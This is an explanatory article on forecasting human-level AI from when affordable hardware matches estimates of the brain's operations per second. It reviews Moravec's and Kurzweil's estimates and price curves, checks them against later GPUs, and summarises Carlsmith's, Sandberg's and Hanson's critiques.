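# Forecasting AGI by when hardware matches the human brain

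## The method and the dates it gave

Forecasting by hardware parity is a way to predict when human-level AI will arrive, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work a person can. The forecaster estimates how many operations per second a computer would need to do what a human brain does (the *brain estimate*), then extends the long fall in the price of computing to find the year when an affordable machine will reach that estimate. That year is the date of *hardware parity*. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, worked on the idea from the early 1970s. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, brought it to a much larger audience from about 1999. Both expected cheap machines to reach parity in or near the 2020s, so anyone can now check that part of their forecasts against hardware on sale.

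The method by itself gives only a date for hardware. A date for human-level AI also requires an assumption about software, and both men usually gave a later date for the AI than for the hardware. A long-running dispute about Moravec comes from confusing the two dates.

### The formula

Call the brain estimate B, the speed that $1,000 buys in the starting year C, and the time that price-performance takes to double D. (Price-performance is the computing speed that a fixed sum buys.) The starting machine falls short by a factor of B/C, and each doubling halves the shortfall, so:

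year of hardware parity = starting year + D × log₂(B/C)

Moravec's best-known estimate of the brain's computing power, which he scaled up from the retina, is 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second), or 10^14 instructions per second. In *Rise of the Robots* (*Scientific American*, 1999), he estimated that a typical PC would have to be at least a million times more powerful to match a brain. A million is about 2^20, so the gap is about 20 doublings. Counting from 1999, a PC would match the brain in 2019 if price-performance doubles every 12 months, in 2029 if it doubles every 18 months, and in 2039 if it doubles every 24 months.

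Moravec did not settle on one of these. The 1999 article allowed 30 or 40 years to close the gap, which fits a doubling time of 18 to 24 months, although he had just written that computer power for a given price doubled every year in the 1990s. A year later, *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) kept the millionfold gap but shortened the wait to two or three decades. The starting figure is also imprecise. High-end desktop machines of 1999 already ran at about 1,000 MIPS, so they were short of the target by a factor of a hundred thousand, not a million. Closing that smaller gap takes over three fewer doublings, which shortens the forecast by three to seven years.

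Because the formula takes a logarithm, errors in the brain estimate have a limited effect on the date. A tenfold error moves it by 3.3 doublings. Kurzweil therefore argued that errors of several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) shift the forecast by only a few years, which is true as long as doublings come quickly. An error in the doubling time matters much more. Changing it from 12 months to 24 moves Moravec's date by 20 years, as much as a millionfold error in the brain estimate would with 12-month doublings.

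### The price curves

The forecast therefore depends mostly on the price curve, and both men put a lot of work into theirs. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, plotted the MIPS that $1,000 bought from 1900 onwards. Mechanical and electromechanical calculators improved a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, or a doubling about every four years. From 1940 to 1980, computing power per dollar grew a millionfold, doubling every two years. He put the doubling time at 18 months in the 1980s and at 12 months in the late 1990s. Because the doubling time kept shrinking, his line curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth would make a straight line.

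He knew that engineers were predicting an end to this progress, but replied that they had also predicted one in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on chips were approaching 3 micrometres, and that the industry had then sped up. He thought existing techniques would last about another decade and new kinds of component would then take over. He concluded that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

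The largest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, within a factor of a hundred of the brain estimate, and Moravec expected their successors to pass it within a decade. He still based his forecast on home computers, for two reasons. First, supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars, and he saw no reason to use one to imitate a single person when physicists needed it for problems that nothing else could handle. Humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. Second, general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the machines available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS because budgets shrank and laboratories bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones.

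Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, treated the acceleration of computing progress as a law. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. In his account, integrated circuits were the fifth technology to sustain this growth, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

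His model has two steps. Computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, W, and knowledge grows in proportion to V, since engineers design new computers with the old ones. That gives ordinary exponential growth. Then he lets spending on computers, N, grow exponentially too, and makes the growth of knowledge proportional to N × V. The growth rate now itself grows exponentially. (The simplified formula he prints for this case has an exponent that rises only with the square of time, which is a weaker result than the one his assumptions imply.) The curve he fitted to the data does have the full double-exponential form:

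operations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The doubling time in this formula is about four years in 1900, 14 months in 2000 and 11 months in 2025. Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 operations per second, two hundred times Moravec's estimate, and the curve reaches that level late in 2023.

### The forecasts

The table lists the dates for hardware and intelligence separately. Few of the entries in the last column refer to human-level AI in the sense used here. Moravec usually meant a robot that equals people in body as well as mind, and Kurzweil used the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. Moravec's early entries are based on his recollection in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) and an essay from the time, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976). The 1995 entry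 comes from his *Robots Inherit Human Minds*.

| Forecast | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Hardware date | Date for human-level intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10^12 | About 1984, with an Apollo-scale effort costing a few billion dollars | None separate from the hardware |
| Moravec, 1976 | Up to a million times the usual AI computer | Ten years | Human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade" |
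| Moravec, late 1970s | Not restated | About 20 years, in a supercomputer, with the effort of a weapons laboratory | None separate from the hardware |
| Moravec, *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10^13 | Before 2010 for $10 million; by 2030 for $1,000 | Within about 50 years, so by the late 2030s |
| Moravec, 1995 | Not restated | Not restated | Robots surpass people in about 50 years |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 machine in the 2020s | Humanlike robots before 2050 |
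| Moravec, 1999 | 10^14 | 30 or 40 years | A humanlike robot by 2040, surpassing people well before 2050 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 to 2005 | 2 × 10^16, later 10^16 | Supercomputer by 2010; $1,000 machine between 2019 and 2023 | Turing test by 2029; Singularity in 2045 |

Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) gave 2019 as the year a $1,000 machine would match the brain. His 2001 essay puts parity "around the year 2023" in its list of model results but around 2020 in its main text. The fitted formula doesn't support the earlier date, since it yields only about 10^15 for 2020, well below the essay's brain estimate of 2×10^16. By the time of Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), he had halved that estimate to 10^16 and still said 2020.

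Over 25 years, Moravec moved his hardware date from the mid-1980s to about 2030, mainly because he assumed a much smaller budget. That budget fell from a few billion dollars to $1,000, which adds about 21 doublings to the progress required. His estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold, which adds another 6.6. At 18 months per doubling, the two changes add about 42 years to 1984, giving 2026. He kept roughly the same trend throughout but gave up hope that somebody would pay for a big machine early, first through an Apollo project for AI and then through an AI supercomputer.

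Sources give different prices for the machine forecast in Moravec's 1988 book, but the two versions hardly conflict. In 2004 Moravec recalled predicting that a $10,000 computer would reach 10^13 operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. The book itself, whose wording should settle what he predicted, forecasts a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. For the price to fall that far in 20 years, computing power per dollar must double every 18 months, and at that rate the machine would cost $10,000 in about 2025.

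Kurzweil dates the Singularity, a change so fast that it ruptures human history, by applying the same method to all of humanity. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), by AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the argument. In his forecast, $1,000 buys 10^17 operations per second in the early 2030s, and the world spends about $10^12 a year on computing. The machines built in a single year can then perform at least 10^26 operations per second, which is Kurzweil's figure for all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone buys 10^26 operations per second, so the machines built in a year have a billion times the computing power of all human brains, and Kurzweil places the Singularity then.

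AI Impacts could find no reason for the factor of a billion. If machines equal to all of humanity arrive every year from the early 2030s, it is unclear why that would not already be a profound disruption. The argument also compares a year's production with a standing population, though this changes little if computers last only a few years. More seriously, Kurzweil describes software progress as fast but does not estimate how many years it will take relative to hardware. The calculation therefore gives 2045 as the date for an arbitrary quantity of hardware, and does not establish when machines will have matching intelligence.

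### Did Moravec predict AGI for 2010?

The most prominent modern attack on the method is *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI. It tells the history of such forecasts through a series of dialogues. In the first, an imaginary Moravec presents *Mind Children* and projects strong AI for "2010 or thereabouts". If the real Moravec had said that, the method would have failed its first clear test.

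Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments that this was uncharitable and probably a misreading. He quoted the sentence about the $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and the $1,000 personal computer by 2030, and read the surrounding text as predicting large effects from AI sometime between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, checked the book and found predictions of human-equivalent computing power on a personal computer in 40 years (2028) and of machines that surpass people in every important way within 50. The essayist Gwern Branwen added that the 1998 paper treats cheap hardware as a precondition for research to properly begin.

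Yudkowsky answered that the book and the paper are a decade apart, and that Moravec may have updated a failing argument in the meantime. Moravec's dates do not support that suggestion. In 1988 he predicted the $1,000 machine for 2030, and in 1998 he predicted it for "before 2030". He had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold, but he also thought prices were falling faster. His dates for humanlike intelligence stayed between the late 2030s and 2050.

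Moravec's 2010 date was for a supercomputer that matched the human brain, and by the mid-1980s he no longer expected AI researchers to be given one. It is therefore wrong to say that he forecast human-level AI by 2010. His 1976 essay did contain a forecast that failed, since it suggested human equivalence within about a decade.

### The curves against real hardware

Moravec's 1988 hardware forecasts came true early. In 2004 he noted that Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10^13 operations per second, well before his deadline and below his forecast price. He had also forecast that a personal machine would perform 10^13 operations per second for $1,000. In 2017 Nvidia began to sell a graphics card, the GTX 1080 Ti, that performs about 1.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s for $699, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Gwern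 (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, calls the $1,000 forecast "remarkably accurate", although its date was about 13 years too late.

The later target of 10^14 is a closer call. Nvidia's RTX 5080, on sale since January 2025 at a list price of $999, performs 5.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers, the usual standard of precision. That is a little over half the target. But $1,000 in 1998 was worth about $2,000 in 2025, and the RTX 5090, listed at $1,999, performs just over 10^14. Shops have often charged more than the list price, and the rest of the computer costs extra. Even so, the hardware arrived in the decade Moravec named. Neural networks can also run on much less precise numbers. With 4-bit numbers, which have only 16 possible values, the RTX 5080 reaches about 9 × 10^14 operations per second. Nvidia advertises twice that, assuming that half the values in the network are zeros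 that the chip can skip.

Moravec's forecast looks better when computing power is measured in FLOP/s on a graphics card than in his original unit, millions of instructions per second (MIPS) on a general-purpose processor. A 16-core desktop chip that runs at 5 gigahertz and completes four instructions per cycle in each core reaches 320,000 MIPS, about 1/300 of the 100 million he estimated for the brain. Graphics chips are fast because they do the same operation on thousands of numbers at once. This suits image processing, which Moravec based his estimate on, so FLOP/s on a graphics card seems the fairer comparison. Measured in his original unit, though, the hardware is behind his forecast.

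Moravec's date was about right, but his trend was wrong for most of the period because the upward bend did not continue. The research group Epoch AI examined 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 and found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, or about every two years for the models popular in machine learning. At two and a half years per doubling, the gain from 1999 to 2025 would have been roughly a thousandfold, while Moravec needed a millionfold. Faster progress in the first few years and the one-off jump from general-purpose processors to graphics chips must account for the difference.

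Supercomputers also arrived earlier than Moravec forecast and later than Kurzweil did. In 1998 Moravec allowed a decade for them to reach 10^14, and IBM's Blue Gene/L was there by August 2005, according to Forbes, three years early. Kurzweil had repeated a projection that Blue Gene would reach 10^15 by that year, and he expected a supercomputer to reach 2 × 10^16 by 2010. Japan's K computer passed 10^16 in November 2011, and no machine exceeded 2 × 10^16 on the standard benchmark until China's Tianhe-2 in 2013.

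A three-year miss is small, but the miss for the $1,000 machine is large because the accelerating curve had longer to run. Kurzweil's formula yields 5 × 10^16 operations per second for 2025, about 900 times what the RTX 5080 does on 32-bit numbers and about 55 times what it does on 4-bit numbers without the zero-skipping. Adjusting for inflation would roughly halve these gaps. Kurzweil had counted on a saving of at least a hundredfold from circuits specialised for neural networks, and going from 32-bit to 4-bit arithmetic on this card saves a factor of 16. If performance doubles every two and a half years from the 4-bit figure in 2025, the formula now puts hardware parity at about 2034 for Kurzweil's lower brain estimate and 2036 for his higher one.

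## Estimating the brain's operations per second

Nobody can measure the brain's operations per second directly, because neurons do not execute instructions. A forecaster has to estimate how much computing would do the same job. Moravec picked a part of the brain whose work programs could already imitate, and scaled up from the computing power those programs needed. Kurzweil counted the brain's connections and assigned a number of calculations per second to each. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, called Moravec's approach the functional method and Kurzweil's the mechanistic method.

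The two methods tend to disagree even when the same person applies both, as the computer scientist Ralph Merkle did in 1989. His *Brain limits* multiplies 10^15 synapses (the junctions between neurons) by about ten impulses a second to get 10^16 operations per second. His estimate scaled up from the retina was 10^12 to 10^14.

### Moravec's retina calculation

The retina is a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec chose it because neuroscientists understood it unusually well and robot-vision programs did similar work. About a million nerve fibres carry its output to the brain, and each one signals an edge or a movement in a small patch of the image. By Moravec's reckoning the retina processes about ten such images a second, and a robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for a single detection:

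1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying the retina's processing rate by that ratio gives 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS, for the whole brain.

The estimate depends heavily on which brain-to-retina ratio is used. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and the retina about 10^8, so scaling by neuron count would multiply by only 1,000 and give 10^12 operations per second. Moravec's 1988 figure of 10^13 implies a ratio of 10,000, between the neuron ratio and the volume ratio. (Carlsmith credits the 1988 book with 10^14, but Moravec later recalled 10^13.) Moravec distrusted neuron counts because the retina's neurons are smaller and more tightly packed than average, and by 1998 he was scaling by volume alone. The volume ratio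 is also uncertain. Moravec put the retina's mass at 0.02 grams, but Carlsmith cites another estimate of 0.4 grams, which would cut the ratio to about 4,000 and the brain estimate to 4 × 10^12.

Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain works out to only 1,000 per neuron. He conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. His estimate assumes very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, so it already depends on good software.

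Moravec used chess to check his brain estimate of 100 million MIPS (10^14 instructions per second). Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used special chips that did the work of a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, about 1/30 of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, which would make the numbers agree. But he had no separate measurement of that efficiency. If his brain estimate had been 10^16, Kasparov's efficiency would have been about 1/3,000, which is no less believable. Only an estimate below Deep Blue's 3 × 10^12 would have failed the test, because it would imply an efficiency above 1. *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (Moravec 1998), a preview chapter of his next book, reaches the same estimate without mentioning chess.

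Moravec also compared the brain with computers by memory. Computers had long carried about one megabyte for each MIPS. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, which corresponds to 100 million MIPS at the same ratio. Moravec explained the ratio by saying that such a machine takes about a second to run through its memory, a convenient pace for people. The match with his earlier estimate of the brain's speed depends on his guess of one byte per synapse.

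### Kurzweil's count of connections

Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The rate of 200 is the doubtful factor because it is closer to a maximum than an average. In his 2005 book, it follows from the five milliseconds a connection takes to reset. Carlsmith thinks a typical connection receives a signal only 0.1 to 1 times a second. With Kurzweil's 10^14 connections and one operation per signal, that gives 10^13 to 10^14 operations per second, no higher than Moravec's figure.

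Kurzweil's later numbers moved in that direction. His 2005 book's estimate of 10^16 calculations per second comes from the same multiplication, rounded down. In that book he also got 10^14 by scaling up from a program that locates sounds, and 10^15 by scaling up from a simulation of part of the cerebellum. He allowed 10^19 for a simulation detailed enough to reproduce an individual's personality. In his 2012 book he divided the neocortex into "pattern recognizers" that each need about 300,000 calculations per second, for a total of 10^14.

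On Kurzweil's own price curve, lowering the estimate of the brain's operations per second from 2 × 10^16 to 10^14 brings hardware parity forward by seven years, from late 2023 to 2016. Yet when asked how long it would take to build a functioning artificial brain, he told O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain*, that he had "consistently said 2029", and the publisher's description of his book *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) repeats that year. Since his date stayed the same despite a two-hundredfold change in the brain estimate, it must depend mostly on something else, presumably his expectations about software.

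### Sandberg's objections

*Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson et al., 1998) contains objections to Moravec's paper and his replies to most of them. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, examined the brain estimate most closely. He doubted that the retina is typical of the brain, because it is highly optimised for one job and has to be flat, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute much more.

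Sandberg also rejected scaling by volume, because the tissues differ, and preferred to count neurons. He took the brain to have 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina and concluded that Moravec's estimate might be "one or two orders of magnitude too small". But multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 1,000 to 10,000 gives 1 to 10 million MIPS, so by his reasoning Moravec's estimate of 100 million was ten to a hundred times too large.

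His independent count did give a higher number. He grouped the 30 billion cells of the cortex into columns of about 100 neurons and rounded the number of columns to 10^8. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 10^14 links. At 100 signals per second per link and one instruction per signal, the total is 10^16 instructions per second. Without the rounding, the total would be nine times as high, because 30 billion divided by 100 is 3 × 10^8 and the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns.

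Moravec agreed that the retina is untypical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computational comparison for it. He thought his estimate could be too high, because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin that evolution may have packed more computation into it than into ordinary brain tissue. It could also be too low, because the rest of the brain does not need to be transparent and may have better designs as a result. He defended scaling by volume by arguing that evolution could make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, for the same materials and energy, and so should maximise useful computation per unit of volume. He saw little value in counting signals, since what matters is the final computation, "not the fuss in doing it".

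That last reply is a good one, but it relies on an assumption behind the mechanistic method, that Moravec knows everything the retina computes. He told another commentator that his approach covered all the relevant mechanisms unless the retina "provides results no one yet suspects". Neuroscientists have since catalogued many functions besides detecting edges and motion. Carlsmith notes that the retina also anticipates movement, signals when an expected stimulus fails to appear, and suppresses vision while the eye jumps. These functions make the 1,000 MIPS estimate incomplete, but nobody has shown that they require much computation, so we don't know how far off it is.

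### Copying the brain in detail

In 2008 Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain, which means running a copy of its structure on a computer. The amount depends on how much detail the copy needs. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* gives their figures for the three levels of detail their workshop participants thought most plausible, with the earliest year in which $1 million would buy the hardware. The earlier dates come from extending the price trend of supercomputers, and the later ones from extending the slower trend of ordinary computers.

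| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network (simplified neurons that fire) | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology (electrical activity within each neuron) | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolome (chemical concentrations within each neuron) | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |

The 2019 date was much too early. By Carlsmith's figures, the V100, an Nvidia chip for AI, cost about $10,000 for 10^14 FLOP/s in 2020, so a million dollars bought about 10^16 FLOP/s, a hundredth of the requirement. In 2025, a million dollars' worth of RTX 5080 cards provided about 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers. If the computing power a million dollars buys keeps doubling every two and a half years, it will reach 10^18 FLOP/s in about 2035. The 10^18 target may be too low. Carlsmith noticed that it does not seem to fit the method behind the other rows,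 since 10^15 connections, each needing 10 FLOP a thousand times a second, require 10^19 FLOP/s.

How much detail a brain emulation needs is still an open question. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, there is no official list of the components an emulation must model. These figures are poor targets for forecasting human-level AI anyway, because a machine might do everything a brain does without copying its chemistry.

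### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts on behalf of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which wanted the number for its forecasts of what human-level AI would cost to train.

His mechanistic estimate starts with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 signals a second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. At the low end, a signal takes a single addition or multiplication. The high end allows for more complicated synapses and for learning. Working out when each neuron fires takes a similar amount of computation, from 10^13 FLOP/s with the simple units of artificial neural networks to 10^17 with the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a standard set of equations for the electrical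 currents in a neuron.

These budgets could be far too low or far too high. One research group trained a neural network to reproduce a detailed model of a single cortical neuron, and it needed about 10^7 FLOP for each millisecond of activity, which comes to 10^21 FLOP/s for a whole brain. Carlsmith showed how the method can overestimate by applying it to the V100 chip, whose speed is known. The chip has 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion clock cycles per second, so one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 200,000 times what the chip can do. Overall, he found the case for smaller numbers stronger.

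For the functional method, he reworked Moravec's calculation with two recent neural networks that predict the retina's signals. Scaled to a full retina, they would need about 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's 10^9. To get from the retina to the whole brain, he multiplied by between 1,000, based on neurons, and a million, based on synapses. This gives 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain using Moravec's retina figure, and 10^16 to 10^20 using the neural networks.

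Carlsmith gives these higher numbers little weight, for good reasons. The networks predict the exact signals of individual cells, which is harder than detecting edges and motion, and their size partly reflects their designers' choices. Image-recognition networks take in much larger pictures and do some of the same work with a similar amount of computation. He also scaled up from an image-recognition network to the whole brain and got 10^13 to 3 × 10^17, but he had to guess what share of the visual cortex does comparable work, and a colleague suggested that this question may not have a meaningful answer.

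The limit method uses physics to set a ceiling. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy. An ideal computer that erases bits as ordinary chips do could therefore perform at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s on the brain's power supply of about 20 watts. The brain might exceed this ceiling if it computes in ways that erase few bits, but several of the experts thought the true requirement was well below it. Carlsmith only briefly discussed his remaining method, which works from communication within the brain.

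In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required below 10%. He warned that neuroscientists have reached no consensus and that the experts willing to talk to him may have favoured low estimates.

### What a single number leaves out

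Carlsmith avoids calling any of these figures "equivalent" to the brain. He compares the question to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge, which depends on the design of the brick bridge. "Equivalent" could mean the least computing that performs the same tasks by any means, the amount needed to perform them in a brain-like way, or the amount needed by a system that engineers could realistically find. Nobody knows how far apart these numbers are. Carlsmith avoids choosing among them by estimating only how much computing is enough. The minimum could be much lower than his estimate, in which case hardware would match the brain correspondingly earlier.

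Operations per second also leave out memory, where the cheap hardware of the 2020s is far behind the brain. Moravec estimates the brain's memory at 100 terabytes. The RTX 5080 comes within a factor of two of his target for speed, but it has only 16 gigabytes of memory, about 1/6,000 of his estimate. Carlsmith mentions that a lack of memory also constrained a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who could not store its 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths and had to regenerate its anatomy at every time step.

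Moving data may be a tighter constraint than arithmetic. As a computer grows, the number of links between its processors grows faster than the number of processors, and the brain devotes much of its energy and mass to wiring. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* therefore measures the brain in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a benchmark for how fast a computer passes information along the links of a large network. It multiplies 1.8 × 10^14 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 signals per synapse per second to get 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The best supercomputer in the November 2014 rankings reached 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, near the bottom of that range.

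Among the few supercomputers that AI Impacts compared, TEPS rose roughly in proportion to FLOP/s. If the same ratio holds for brains, the brain's estimated TEPS converts to between 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, at least ten times what Carlsmith thought would probably be enough. The conversion is speculative, since a brain may need much more communication per calculation than a supercomputer.

### From uncertainty to years

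A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 covers about 13 doublings, or 20 years if price-performance doubles every 18 months. The published estimates that AI Impacts collected run from 10^12 to 10^28, which is 53 doublings, or 80 years. The top figure comes from counting microtubules, protein filaments inside cells, as computing elements. There is little reason to accept it. Wlodzislaw Duch, another of Moravec's commentators, pointed out that such filaments occur in the cells of all animals and plants, and he saw no evidence that they compute anything.

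At the recent pace of one doubling every two and a half years, hardware would take 33 years to go from the bottom of Carlsmith's range to the top. The table extends this trend from the RTX 5080, the $1,000 card from 2025 discussed earlier. It treats instructions, calculations and FLOP as the same thing, which is only roughly true. Using 4-bit numbers makes each date about ten years earlier, if the brain's work can be done at such low precision.

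| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Who gave it | $1,000 card, 32-bit | $1,000 card, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Moravec, 1988; Carlsmith's low end | 2017 | Before 2025 |
| 10^14 | Moravec, 1998; Kurzweil, 2012 | 2027 | Before 2025 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith, probably enough | 2035 | 2025 |
| 10^16 | Sandberg, 1998; Kurzweil, 2005 | 2044 | 2034 |
| 10^17 | Carlsmith's high end | 2052 | 2042 |

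If price-performance doubled every year, as Kurzweil expected, the dates in this table would span only 13 years. At the pace since 2006, even someone who knew the future price of computing exactly could not tell whether a $1,000 card already matched the brain in 2017 or will do so in the 2050s.

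## Whether software arrives with the hardware

By Moravec's 1988 brain estimate, a $1,000 graphics card matched the brain in 2017, but nobody that year could program one to think like a person. Moravec and Kurzweil had both allowed for such a gap. Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" in his 2005 book, as quoted by AI Impacts, and Moravec told his critics that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly received enormous computers. Both still expected the software soon after the hardware, for different reasons. Moravec thought that computing power sets the pace of AI research. Kurzweil thought that by the end of the 2020s neuroscientists would work out how the brain does its job and engineers would borrow its methods.

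### Moravec's case for computing power

Moravec's main evidence was that AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS for thirty years. A 1960s laboratory paid a few million dollars for nearly that speed, a research group in the early 1980s paid $100,000, and by 1990 a $1,000 personal computer was as fast. Researchers then had no reason to buy anything cheaper, so they began to get faster machines. The computing power available to a single AI program doubled yearly, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. In those years, programs became able to read print, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the United States.

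Moravec also matched abilities to computer speeds. In robot vision, 1 MIPS was enough to follow a white line, 10 MIPS to follow a complex grey patch, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. Faster machines changed the methods too. At around 10 MIPS, programs that read printed letters used feature detectors that programmers had built by hand. Above 100 MIPS, such programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992, learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. Moravec could therefore explain the correlation between speed and ability, because a program with enough computing power can learn what its programmers are unable to write down.

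Computer chess comes closest to a controlled comparison of AI progress with and without faster hardware. Computer companies lent their best machines to chess programmers for the publicity, so chess programs weren't limited to the 1 MIPS available to other AI research. They improved steadily while the rest of AI stood still. Moravec attributed the improvement to a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore.

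His other argument came from evolution. Natural selection produced human intelligence through small steps, each useful in itself, and by his count this took at most about 10^18 "survival experiments". Engineers could follow the same path and study the biological solutions when they got stuck. He proposed four decades of robot development, roughly paralleling 400 million years of vertebrate evolution, and expected robots to perceive and move as well as a lizard by 2010. A path of small steps is a good reason to think human-level AI is possible, but it is weak evidence about the date, because nobody knows how long engineers need for each step, and the robots of 2010 could not hunt, climb and find their way as a lizard does.

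### Hanson's and Duch's objections

The economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress was supposed to depend on the typical researcher's computer or on the largest one that any AI researcher could use. In the first case, a funder could speed up progress by dismissing nearly all the researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. In the second, Moravec had to show that the largest machine had not become more powerful either, but Hanson believed that some laboratories had owned Connection Machines, computers with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

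In 1992 Moravec adapted a robot program to a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors in half a dozen ways, but he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it because the processors communicated too slowly. His desktop computer ran at 20 MIPS. He also calculated that giving all the equipment to 1% of the laboratories would multiply their computing power by a hundred, equivalent to about seven years of progress, but that the political fallout would probably cut AI funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that the chosen laboratories would still each have ten times as much computing power as before, so by Moravec's logic pooling would still be worthwhile.

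Moravec then put his intuition into a toy model. A researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a computer. That sum buys 100 MIPS in the first year and twice as much each year after. Human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, a millionfold increase, so researchers with one ordinary computer each must wait until about year 20. A funder who keeps the total computer budget at $100 million a year can shorten the wait by sharing it among fewer people:

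| Researchers | Yearly computer budget for each | Hardware is sufficient in |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | Year 20 |
| 500 | $200,000 | Year 19 |
| 125 | $800,000 | Year 17 |
| 10 | $10 million | Year 14 |

Each date holds only if the remaining researchers make all the necessary discoveries in time. Moravec did not think a group of ten could, because the work takes a great deal of trial and error, much of it depends on luck, and ten people would have too few "lottery tickets".

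Hanson replied that this was only the start of a model. Moravec still had to say how many trials AI requires, what each one costs, and how the rate of successful trials depends on both researchers and machines. Hanson added that if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people when the hardware became cheap enough. The objection seriously weakens Moravec's model, in which computing power sets the earliest possible date for AI. Whether anyone meets that date depends on the rate of discovery, which he left out.

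Hanson also questioned Moravec's choice of examples. Chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting were fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed to need too much computing power. Those researchers worked instead on problems where they thought the obstacle was their programs' lack of knowledge, which faster chips would not obviously fix. Moravec answered that the founders of AI had made a "giant mistake" in trying to reproduce only the conscious surface of thought. He said that most human intuition is unconscious and takes trillions of operations per second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether progress in acquiring that knowledge would also keep pace with hardware. Moravec replied only that computing power was the pacing factor "under current circumstances".

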